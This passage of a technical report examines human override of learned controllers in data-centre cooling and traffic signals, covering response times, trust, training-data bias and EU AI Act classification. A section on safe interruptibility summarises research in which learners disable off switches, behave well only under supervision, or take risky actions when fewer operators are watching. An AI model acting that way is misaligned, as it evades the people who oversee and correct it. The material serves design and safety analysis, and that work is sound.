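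| Vetoing an action | An operator stops the controller from switching off a chiller | Plant operator; technician on site | Nobody notices the action in time |
| Changing the limits | A manager lowers the highest permitted water temperature before a heat wave | Facility manager or signal engineer, with a second person's agreement | The new limit leaves no permitted action |
| Giving a direct command | A police officer holds a green for a procession | Plant operator; police; ambulance crews | The command is unsafe, or stays in force too long |
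| Leaving AI mode | An operator returns the plant to rule-based control | Anyone on shift at the site | The fallback controller isn't ready |

If nobody responds, a command that needs approval lapses, while one that is open to veto goes ahead. Approval therefore suits changes that can wait, such as next week's signal plan. It suits a cooling plant less well, because keeping the old setpoints while server load rises can cause harm.

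Changing a safety limit needs the most care because it affects every later command, and weeks may pass before the weather or the load reveals a mistake. At Google, according to Gamble and Gao, data-centre operators define the safety limits against which the program checks its actions. This gives people who know the plant control over the limits, but somebody also needs to check their entries.

Several organisations may share these powers at one site. CyrusOne, which owns the Aurora data centre where the CME outage occurred, had outsourced operation of about 50 North American sites to the property company JLL, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). CME, the tenant, decided whether to move trading to its backup site. CRN Asia's *Digital Realty opens new Global Command Center in Singapore* describes regional centres that remotely handle alarms and incidents for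 a company with over 300 data centres. Staff in such a centre could take a plant out of AI mode, but they can't reset a chiller on its roof. The contracts should specify who holds each power, and on-site staff should be able to leave AI mode without waiting for off-site permission.

### What people know and can do

People sometimes learn of an event before any sensor detects it. A technician may know that a colleague will shut a pump at two o'clock, but the controller detects the change only when the flow stops. A traffic officer may hear over the radio that a crash has closed a road several minutes before the detectors register unusual traffic. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) records that, in the Brookhaven outage, staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started.

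People can also act on equipment that the cooling controller doesn't command. Brookhaven's staff shut down computers to reduce the heat. Microsoft's staff did the same on 30 August 2023, after a lightning strike caused a voltage dip at a data-centre campus in Sydney. Chillers across the campus stopped, and 13 needed a manual restart. The staff went from building to building, and by the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the pipes was so warm that the chillers' own protection prevented them from starting.

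The timeline below combines Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023) and Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*. None of these accounts mentions a learned controller.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The voltage dips |
| 08:43 | Five chillers that serve two data halls fail to restart |
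| About 09:41 | Staff reach the roof to inspect the chillers |
| 10:30 | Monitors alert the storage and database teams to rising failure rates |
| 11:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | Staff decide to shut down the remaining equipment in both halls |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | Temperatures in the halls are back within limits |

Shutting down the servers let the water cool, and the chillers were running 38 minutes later. A program that sets only fan speeds and water temperatures could not have shut down the servers, however well it was trained.

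The decision also involved aims that a cooling reward leaves out. Staff accepted a definite loss of service to protect customers' data and the hardware. A designer could try to include that trade-off in the reward, but someone would first have to assign a value to each outcome. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such values even for ordinary temperature violations.

Responsibility is another reason to allow override. A plant manager who has to answer for an overheated hall needs a way to prevent it, and the law may require one too. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists loss of control, poor visibility of how the software decides and lack of accountability among data-centre operators' common objections. An off switch addresses only the loss of control. An operator who can't see what the controller is trying to do has little basis for deciding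 when to stop it.

### Where people go wrong

The CME outage shows the risk of giving operators unlimited control. It began when staff didn't follow a procedure, and the first repairs made it worse. Industry executives cited by Carrier Management said such incidents can happen where a site lacks basic automatic temperature controls and automation that can override human lapses. The executives are unnamed and may include competitors, but their point is sound, because a plant that accepts every command can't stop an operator from making a dangerous mistake.

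Slow responses are another weakness. In Sydney, staff took an hour to reach the roof after a voltage dip affected much of a large site at once. That delay is weak evidence of how quickly they would deal with one faulty chiller, but a fault in a learned controller could also affect many machines at once, because one program commands all of them.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, described how automation undermines the skills operators need to override it. Operators must still check that the system works and, when it doesn't, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find the fault. Operators acquire both by running the plant, which automation now does for them. The Morning Paper's *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes her remark that physical skills fade without use, "particularly the refinements of gain and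 timing", where gain means how strongly to adjust a control. An operator who has lost the feel for a slow chiller plant might lower a setpoint, see no change after ten minutes and lower it again, although the first change was enough.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) highlights another of Bainbridge's points, that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In a cooling plant, staff might stop adjusting chillers on ordinary days and then have to do it on the hottest afternoon of the year, with a broken sensor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her argument that monitoring also suffers, because a supervisor without the skills of the job wouldn't know what to look for. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

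Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants of the early 1980s, so her argument can't be used to estimate how much skill today's cooling or traffic staff lose, but it seems to fit what the industry reports. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls skill loss an often overlooked operational risk. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that 53% of data-centre operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. A site that can't recruit experienced staff has fewer people who had the skills to begin with.

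### Too much trust and too little

In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguish misuse of automation, in which people rely on it too much, from disuse, in which they neglect or switch off automation that would help them. Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person accepts a program's output instead of checking, and so misses a fault that other instruments show. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, since people stop responding to a warning that is usually wrong.

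Surveys suggest that disuse is the more immediate problem in data centres. One yearly question asked whether operators would trust a properly trained AI system to make operational decisions. The share answering yes fell from 76% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, according to FOSS Force (2024). The later surveys by the same organisation, Uptime Institute, ask about separate tasks:

| Task that operators would allow AI to do | 2025 | 2026 |
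|---|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Control equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the tasks listed | 6% | 9% |

Because the question changed, the 58% and the 31% are not evidence of a fall in trust. The figures by task do show that most operators accept AI as an adviser but reject it as a controller, even within preset ranges.

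That refusal may have little to do with learned cooling control. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many respondents were reacting to errors by AI systems in offices and to reports about consumer chatbots. A chatbot's invented facts are poor evidence about a program that searches for chiller setpoints. Operators who distrust the program because of them are likely to override it too often.

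A good controller can also issue commands that look wrong. Google's program spread the cooling load over more machines than staff would have used, and BCOOLER sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to save more energy in the chillers. An operator who knew only the old rules might have cancelled either action. It would also be a mistake to assume that every odd command is sound. A display showing a command's predicted result and the limit closest to being exceeded would help an operator tell good commands from bad ones.

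### Ambulances and police officers

People outside the control room have been able to override traffic signals for decades. An ambulance or fire engine sends a request by infrared light or radio, and the local controller ends the conflicting greens and gives the vehicle's approach a green. Engineers call this preemption. Bus priority usually only lengthens a green or starts it earlier within the normal sequence.

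Preemption leaves the most important limits in place. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the American national rulebook for signs and signals, forbids preemption from shortening the yellow or the red clearance. It allows preemption to shorten pedestrians' crossing time, but a city can keep that time by detecting the ambulance earlier.

At the 50 km/h junction described earlier, the pedestrian clearance, yellow and red clearance together take about 24 seconds, even if the walk signal ends at once. An ambulance at 50 km/h covers roughly 340 metres in that time. If ten cars are queuing in its lane and one leaves every two seconds, the request has to reach the junction when the ambulance is about 610 metres away. With no queue and no pedestrian clearance, about 70 metres would be enough, but people might still be in the road.

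Police officers usually work from a small locked panel on the signal cabinet. One switch sets the signals to flashing. Another lets the officer end each green with a push button. On controllers built to the American NEMA standard, the button has no effect during the yellow and red clearance, which the controller still times. The officer can therefore decide which traffic goes next but can't produce conflicting greens.

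Preemption requests, such as an ambulance's, should still go directly to the local controller after a city installs a learned one. If an ambulance's request had to pass through a cloud program, a failed link could leave the ambulance at a red light. The learned controller needs only a message when preemption begins and another when it ends.

Emergency-vehicle priority at traffic signals also shows that an override needs protection against misuse. Drivers once bought infrared transmitters that imitated an ambulance's, and the United States made their unauthorised use a federal crime in 2005. Modern systems can check a code that identifies the vehicle.

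Cooling plants can copy the principle of traffic-signal preemption, but not all of the detail. Preemption has a single purpose, happens often and ends within a minute or two, whereas a manual chiller command is rarer and may last for days. Chiller plants also have no limit as simple as the length of a yellow light.

### Is there time for a person to act?

An installer can compare two times for each fault:

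time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes the time the equipment needs to respond. If the left side is larger, a person can't be the main protection against that fault. The table uses the times to harm estimated earlier for the 500 kW server hall, the off-ramp and conflicting greens. All the response times, and the time to harm for chiller wear, are illustrative.

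| Fault and person responding | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens, remote operator | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 5 s | Under 2 s |
| All cooling lost, operator on site | 10 s | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min 10 s | Under 1.5 min |
| Cooling 10% short, operator on site | 10 s | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min 10 s | At least 4 min |
| Cooling 10% short, engineer on call | 10 s | 1 min | 30 min | 31 min 10 s | At least 4 min |
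| Queue on a 1,000-foot motorway off-ramp | 4 min | 1 min | 2 min | 7 min | 8 min |
| Chillers that start too often | 1 week | 1 day | 1 hour | About 8 days | Months |

Only an automatic device can deal with conflicting greens or a total loss of cooling. An on-site operator may be able to respond to the 10% shortfall in time, but with less than a minute to spare, so the automatic switch should act first there too. For chiller wear, a weekly check of the log is enough.

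In the off-ramp example, the queue takes four minutes to reach the detector halfway up the ramp, which is half the available time. Moving the detector to a quarter of the way up would save two minutes, probably more than any training could save by shortening the minute the operator takes to decide.

Response times should come from drills, and the slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose an operator usually reacts in three minutes but takes six minutes one time in ten, perhaps because of another alarm. If harm occurs after four minutes, that operator responds too late in a tenth of cases.

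The deadline can also fall well before any damage occurs. In Sydney, the chillers could no longer restart once the water was too warm, so the staff had to find another remedy. The comparison should use the last moment at which the planned action still works.

### Do useful overrides outweigh needless ones?

Being fast enough isn't sufficient if people intervene mostly when nothing is wrong. The average gain from allowing an override is

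gain per situation = p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × C

Here p is the share of situations in which the controller is at fault, c is the share of those faults that the operator catches, and L is the loss avoided by each catch. Of the remaining situations, f is the share in which the operator intervenes needlessly, and C is the loss caused by each needless intervention.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of situations are faulty, the operator catches 80% of them, each fault caught avoids a loss of 100, and each needless override causes a loss of 5. The useful overrides then avoid an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 per situation.

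| Sound situations in which the operator intervenes | Useful overrides per 1,000 situations | Needless overrides per 1,000 situations | Gain per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | +1.36 |
| 20% | 16 | 196 | +0.62 |
| 33% | 16 | 323 | About 0 |
| 40% | 16 | 392 | −0.36 |

At a 5% rate, three out of four overrides are unnecessary, but the ability to override is clearly worth having. A manager who saw only that proportion might wrongly remove the ability.

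An operator override may no longer be worth having if an automatic fallback is already in place. If the fallback catches 18 of the 20 faults in every 1,000 situations, two remain for the operator. Catching 80% of those avoids a loss of 160, while 49 needless overrides still cause a loss of 245. To break even, the operator would have to intervene in no more than about 3% of sound situations. This assumes the remaining faults are no worse than the others, but they may well be, since nobody will have limited the damage from a fault they did not foresee. If each would cause a loss of 1,000, the override is again well worth having.

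The estimated loss from a needless override should include any accidents it causes. If one in a hundred needless overrides causes an accident that adds a loss of 500, the average loss rises from 5 to 10, and the break-even rate falls from 33% to 16%.

It is hard to estimate from ordinary records how often operators catch faults and how often they override correct commands. When an operator overrides a command and nothing bad follows, nobody can tell from the log whether the override prevented harm or was needless. Staged exercises give better estimates. Some should contain a fault, to measure how many faults staff catch, and others an unusual but correct command, to measure how often staff override it.

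### Four policies compared

Under Google's policy, operators can always override the program, and Gamble and Gao state that the override supersedes any action it takes. This policy is right for leaving AI mode, because the plant returns to rules that engineers already know. It is riskier for direct commands. Letting staff set any value at any time would not have prevented the mistake at Aurora.

Another policy, used for traffic signals, allows overrides only within hard limits that apply to operators as well as the controller. But a limit can block the right action in an unforeseen emergency. In Sydney, the chillers' built-in protection prevented them from starting with warm water. Forcing them to start might have cooled the halls, or it might have wrecked the chillers and prolonged the outage. A sensible compromise is two classes of limit. Nobody should be able to change yellow times, red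 clearance or the equipment's own protection from a control room. A second authorised person could relax other limits, such as the two-hour limit on chiller starts, for a fixed period.

A more automated policy puts the fallback controller first and leaves people to set the goals. The comparison of times supports this policy for faults that develop within a few minutes. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data-centre operations in the region, made a similar argument in Microsoft's retrospective on the Sydney incident. Data Center Dynamics reports him as saying that the chillers should have restarted automatically and that people shouldn't have to fix what software can. But the automatic restart failed in Sydney. The pumps never received the signal to run, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*.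 Vigilent, which has sold learned cooling control since 2008, told Smolaks that its product has never caused an outage and credited fail-safes that turn the cooling fully on. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but the fail-safe response it describes is simple and needs no operator.

Human approval of every action is practical only when actions are rare. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and checking each for one minute would take 4.8 hours. Google's operators found it burdensome to carry out recommendations by hand. A junction controller that decides every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to review. In the Traffic-R1 trial, by contrast, staff approved a daily signal plan, and their work took about half an hour a day. Smolaks notes that recommendations alone can't save as much energy as automatic control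 but help operators gain confidence in a program. Approval therefore makes sense for the first weeks of a new controller and for slow changes after that.

Under the best arrangement, operators can always leave AI mode, but their direct commands must stay within limits that apply to everyone. Automatic fallback handles whatever develops faster than people can respond. Plans and limits need human approval, but individual commands do not. The industry seems to expect some mixture of AI and human control. When Uptime Institute (2026) asked 341 people how their data-centre clients would use AI a year later, 37% expected a combination of AI and human intervention for all or most operational decisions.

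### What the control room needs

A documented override can fail because nobody knows which mode the plant is in or nobody has the right password. The times in the table are starting points for a site to adjust.

| Requirement | What to specify | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mode | The display names the controller in charge of each machine and lists every active override | Ask an operator in mid-shift what is controlling a given machine |
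| One action to exit | A switch on site that works without the cloud link | Disconnect the link and use it |
| Authentication | A personal log-in for direct commands; two people for limits | Try an expired account |
| Expiry | Direct commands end after 30 minutes at a junction or 4 hours in a plant unless somebody renews them | Let one expire and watch the handover |
| Logging | Who acted, when, why, and the state of the plant before and after | Reconstruct last month's overrides from the log alone |
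| Drills | Every shift practises leaving AI mode and running the plant without it | Time each step, on a busy day as well as a quiet one |
| Staffing | Enough people on site to finish the work before the deadline | Run the largest credible failure as an exercise |

A one-minute log-in is acceptable before an operator changes the limits, but it is too slow when a hall is overheating and the operator needs to turn off the learned controller. The locked control-room door can protect the off switch instead, since an intruder who used it could at worst return the plant to its old rules. This holds only while the old rules still work, which is another reason to test the fallback controller.

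An expiry time prevents a forgotten override from staying in force for months, but the override ending must never restart a machine that somebody is repairing. Technicians should physically lock the machine's power supply off so that their safety doesn't depend on any software setting.

Drills also show whether the written procedure is workable. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that a well-developed drill might have helped the Sydney team or shown that it needed more people. Donnellan and colleagues found that 89% of operators with a recent damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. The operators were answering in hindsight, but their answers suggest that many procedures had never been tested realistically.

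The right number of staff depends on the task as much as on the size of the site. Suppose that 13 chillers need a manual restart, each takes five minutes, and the water becomes too warm after 90 minutes. Restarting them all takes 65 minutes of work. If staff need an hour to reach the roof, only 30 minutes remain, so the site needs three people. If they can get there in 20 minutes, one person can restart all 13 in time. One person is also enough when the trip takes an hour, if only five chillers are urgent and that person restarts those first.

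In its preliminary report on the Sydney incident, Microsoft blamed a shortage of night staff, and it raised the team from three to seven. It later explained that the original three included only the people who could reset chillers, and concluded that they would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the greatest load.

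## What an override does to a controller that keeps learning

An override changes the plant at once. It also changes what the controller learns if the controller later retrains on the plant's log, because the log contains the combined results of the controller's decisions and the operator's.

### How a dangerous action gets a safe label

Suppose a server hall has a limit of 26 °C and the learned controller slows the fans. Without intervention, the air would reach 27 °C within 15 minutes. An operator sees the temperature climbing and restores the fan speed after five minutes, so the air peaks at 25.5 °C. In the log, the controller's action is followed by a peak half a degree below the limit.

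BCOOLER retrained daily on its own logs, and its labels were susceptible to this error. Luo and colleagues labelled each action with the highest reading in the following 15 minutes, which here would be 25.5 °C. With a decision every five minutes, the window for the previous action also includes part of the override, so one override distorts the labels for two actions. The energy label, which is the average power over the same 15 minutes, would include the operator's extra cooling. The action would therefore appear safer than it was and seem to use more energy. The energy error might discourage the controller from repeating the action, but this is not a reliable safeguard.

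The problem gets worse as operators catch more of these actions, because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts roughly the average label. If operators catch a share c of the actions, the average is 27 − 1.5c °C, which is below the limit once c exceeds two-thirds. At 80% it is 25.8 °C, and the safety filter would accept the action unless its margin for uncertainty exceeded 0.2 °C.

A separate error arises if the log records the command that the controller requested instead of the one that the equipment carried out. If the controller requested slow fans while the fans were running fast, the model learns that slow fans cool the hall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the value function on the executed action. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the executed action to model the plant and the proposed one to train the policy. An installer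 should log both, since nobody can reconstruct a missing one later.

### Four ways to treat the affected data

| Treatment | What the controller learns in this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the data | Nothing about this action | The remaining data can look too safe |
| Mark the peak as censored | The peak would have been at least 25.5 °C | Does not show how much higher |
| Label the action unsafe | Avoid this action in this state | Wrong if the override was needless |
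| Penalise overrides in the reward | Avoid whatever leads to an override | Danger that nobody notices costs nothing |

Dropping the data from overrides often biases what the controller learns. Suppose that slowing the fans leads to 27 °C half the time, when server load happens to rise, and to 25 °C otherwise. If operators intervene only when the temperature climbs, and the installer drops those cases, every remaining record shows 25 °C. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), show that removal is harmless if the chance of an override depends only on the state and the action, but not if it depends on what happens next. Dropping the data therefore suits planned maintenance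 better than emergencies.

Removing only the other controller's data is not enough either. Luo and colleagues eventually trained on BCOOLER's data alone, but the label for its last action before a handover would still include readings from after the other controller took over.

In statistics, a measurement is censored when the true value is known only to lie beyond some limit. The operator's action cooled the hall, so the undisturbed peak would have been at least 25.5 °C. Training can then penalise only predictions below 25.5 °C, which leaves predictions of 25.6 °C and 27 °C equally uncorrected.

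A related method keeps the real readings up to the override and uses the model's forecast for the remaining ten minutes. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, do something similar with a simulated lunar lander. When they treated each override as the end of the task, the lander learned to avoid overrides even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. An installer should therefore check how the training software marks an override. Forecasts would be harder to use for BCOOLER, because Luo and colleagues found it particularly challenging to learn to forecast the highest and lowest readings.

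Labelling the action unsafe gives the controller the clearest training signal, provided the operator was right. If three out of four overrides are needless, as in the earlier example, most of the labels will be wrong and the controller will learn to avoid good actions. The best default is probably to mark the data as censored and add an "unsafe" label only after an engineer has reviewed the case.

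### Avoiding the operator instead of the danger

A penalty for overrides is attractive because it needs no review. In *RLIF*, a robotics paper from Berkeley, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 to the action just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other action, with no other measure of success. In their tests, this method did two to three times as well, on average, as the best methods that copy the person's corrections. The method relies on people intervening more often when the robot's action is bad.

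Training a controller only to avoid overrides may not teach it the task. In one of Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, a supervisor stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. A cooling controller could similarly run every fan at full speed, since nobody would override it.

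Including energy in the reward discourages that, but leaves another loophole. Suppose a risky action saves energy worth 10 and an override carries a penalty of 50. Operators catch 80% of these actions by day but 10% at night, when fewer people are watching, so the expected penalty falls from 40 to 5. If the controller's inputs reveal the time of day, it will learn to avoid the action by day and take it at night, even though the hall heats up just as fast. A penalty on the temperature itself would apply at any hour.

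When the operator reacts slowly, the penalty also falls on the wrong action. With interventions 32 steps late, the penalty-only lander's success rate fell from 62% to 1%. A version that also stayed close to its original policy kept a 99% success rate, but this depends on starting with a reasonably good policy. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention, with the largest share on the last step, and limits how many interventions count so that the penalties don't outweigh the task.

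The case for a penalty is stronger when an automatic filter makes the corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains that a filter can turn many unsafe commands into the same safe one. Those commands then all earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell which was nearly right. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four of ten training runs stalled without a penalty for corrections, and none stalled with one. A filter with a fixed rule works the same way day and night, so avoiding its corrections is much closer to avoiding the danger. A filter that is itself a trained model is less dependable. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites a case where the learner found inputs that defeated such a filter.

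### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong take the opposite approach and ask how a learner can reach the policy it would have learned without interruptions. Their framework has a rule for when an interruption starts, a policy that the learner must follow during it, and a probability θ that the interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and any imposed policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the learner's own policy approaches the best one for a world without interruptions. It still obeys each interruption but does not take future ones into account when choosing its actions.

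They compare two standard algorithms. Both keep a table of action values Q(s, a), and after each step they move the entry for the latest action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

Suppose police take control of a junction at 17:00 every weekday and keep the main road's light green for one minute. At 16:59 the learned controller chooses which road gets the green light. The table gives invented delays in vehicle-minutes, and the example ignores discounting and everything after 17:01.

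| Choice at 16:59 | Delay in the first minute | Second minute, controller's best choice | Second minute, police hold the main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Side street | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Q-learning calculates its totals as if the controller will make the best choice at 17:00. They come to 40 vehicle-minutes for serving the main road and 45 for clearing the side street, so it serves the main road. Sarsa uses what the police did, which raises the main-road total to 60, so it clears the side street before they arrive. If the police came on only a share p of days, Sarsa's estimate for the main road would be 40 + 20p, and it would clear the side street only if p exceeded a quarter. If the police stopped coming, Sarsa would waste 5 vehicle-minutes a day until it had relearned.

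Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces the police's action in the target with one drawn from the controller's own policy. In the example, Safe Sarsa would use 20 instead of 40 for the second minute and choose the main road, as Q-learning does.

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states and actions, a route from every state to every other, bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The controller must also keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do at 17:00 if the police always take over then. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, for example with probability 1/log t at step t. After a million steps, or 58 days with a decision every five seconds, about 7% of interruptions would still fail, which no city could accept from a police switch. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that failure rates that fall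 this slowly cover the worst case, in which somebody tries to interrupt at every step. On real streets, the controller can often learn from similar traffic at times when no police are present.

Ignoring the police is also a poor choice in this example, since it adds 15 vehicle-minutes of delay on every day they come. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem because the learner ought to prepare for them. Langlois and Everitt's work suggests a way to do this. If the log records the controller's request at 17:00 instead of the police's command, Q-learning treats the police as part of the junction. It learns that every request at that hour leads to a main-road green, so it clears the side street beforehand. This works only if the controller's inputs include the time. Unexpected police control should still count as an override, and the log should record the executed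 command.

### Later results and objections

Whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy) or of another one (off-policy) doesn't determine whether it ignores overrides. Earlier researchers had suggested that this distinction explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, but Langlois and Everitt show that a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. They tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the learner could disable its off switch. In the other, it could earn a small reward for drinking whisky that made its later moves erratic.

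| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa using its own next choice | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well in both. A learner that ignores an operator's changes to its commands also ignores changes from other causes, such as a sticking valve. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. Kwesiga and colleagues' junction controller uses such a method, since it has a separate actor network, so the proof for Q-learning does not cover it.

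Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. If it leaves out a danger, a learner that ignores overrides will keep choosing the dangerous action, and an operator must catch it every time. Langlois and Everitt see some benefit in this persistence. In another of their tests, evolution strategies learned to behave well while a supervisor was checking the policy in simulation, then exploited a flaw in the reward during the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and was caught every time, which made the flaw obvious. At a real site, repeated overrides of the same action should lead an engineer to correct the reward or the limit.

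Overriding the controller at one junction can also affect what controllers at neighbouring junctions learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learners which see only their own actions lose safe interruptibility when they learn side by side, because overriding one changes the results for the others. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. The passenger in front often brakes, and the car behind learns to follow so closely that the passenger no longer dares to brake. They propose telling every learner when any of them has been overridden, so that all of them drop that step. A city could send this signal from the junction where police take control to its neighbours. The proof covers learners that store their values in tables, not those that use neural networks.

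### Which deployed controllers this affects

Overrides do not change a policy that stays frozen after offline training. The risk comes when the policy is next retrained, because months of overrides may enter the data at once. The original logs can have the same problem if staff sometimes adjusted the plant by hand.

With daily retraining, an override can affect the next day's decisions. Two wrong labels are a small fraction of a month's data, but there may be little other data so close to the limit. BCOOLER's labels include the effects of whatever the operator did, which makes it more like standard Sarsa than Q-learning. But it has little incentive to avoid its operators, because its reward contains no penalty for overrides and its model predicts only 15 minutes ahead. Wrong temperature labels are the more likely problem. The experiments in which learners avoided supervision used grid worlds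 and simulated landers, not cooling plants or junctions.

Lazic and colleagues' controller had a different weakness because it kept learning only from readings it had predicted badly. If an operator changed a fan speed and the change wasn't logged, the controller would predict the resulting readings badly and therefore learn from them.

A site can check for this damage by keeping every overridden case as a test. After each retraining, engineers give the new model the state before the override and the action the operator stopped. If the old model predicted a peak of 26.8 °C and the new one predicts 25.9 °C, the override has probably made a dangerous action look safe, and the new model should not go into service until somebody has corrected the label.

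## What the law requires of operators and suppliers

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override and stop AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Those duties do not apply to traffic signals or data centres until December 2027, and they may never apply to a cooling controller that only saves energy. Older rules on traffic signals, contracts and negligence already apply, whether or not the control software uses machine learning.

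### Which controllers are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic. It covers a controller only if the controller is a safety component and the infrastructure is critical.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, determines the intended purpose.

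Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes these components more narrowly. In the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". One example is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre.

The table applies these tests to three systems, assuming that the infrastructure is critical.

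| System | Is protection its purpose? | Could its failure endanger people or property? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal controller that chooses the greens | Partly | Yes, for example through a queue on a motorway | High-risk |
| Cooling optimiser | No | It could overheat servers if no fallback takes over | Probably outside, but open to dispute |
| Learned cooling alarm | Yes | Yes, if it misses a real fault | Probably high-risk |

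The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat as high-risk any system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. They also include control systems that give some road users priority, because a malfunction could cause gridlock, delay ambulances or make crashes more likely. Traffic analysis that does not itself trigger changes is not included. Amap's system in Beijing only suggests timings to the police, so it would have a better case for exemption than one that controls the lights directly.

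A city should assume that a learned signal controller is a safety component. Under the guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A supplier could argue that the local controller and conflict monitor already prevent conflicting greens, but neither would stop a queue from reaching a motorway.

The cooling optimiser is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save energy, and the guidelines exclude systems that only optimise efficiency or cost. If an independent fallback controller keeps the servers cool when the optimiser fails, the failure poses little danger.

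The opposing reading is based on the consequences of failure. A program that switches off too many chillers can damage servers, which are property. The new definition mentions property, but the clause that brings dangerous optimisers back into scope mentions only "health and safety", so it is unclear whether a risk of damaged equipment is enough to bring one back. The word "solely" also matters if a supplier advertises safety features. BCOOLER's filter, for example, rejects commands that might break a temperature limit, and advertising such a filter as protection against overheating would give the product a safety purpose.

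A good fallback may take a cooling plant's optimiser outside the high-risk rules. The case for excluding an optimiser is stronger if it works above local PID loops and has a tested fallback. The case for applying the rules is stronger if a program sets fans and valves directly and has no fallback.

Suppliers should not rely on the argument that the plant can run without their program, because Recital 55 treats this as a normal feature of a safety component. The guidelines use the argument to exclude traffic analysis, but also to include a detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which they compare to an emergency button.

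A cooling alarm that uses a trained model resembles the fire-alarm example. A thermometer that sounds a buzzer at 30 °C is not an AI system, so the Act does not cover it. A learned alarm that protects only against slower computing might not be covered either, because the guidelines require a risk of physical harm or damage.

On the European Commission's reading, the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The same signal controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. An operator may keep its status confidential, but it can still require compliance in the purchase contract without giving a reason. The Act also exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects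 this exemption to be of little use for critical infrastructure.

All of this could change, because the Commission drafted the guidelines before the Omnibus changed the definition. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. No court appears to have classified a learned signal or cooling controller.

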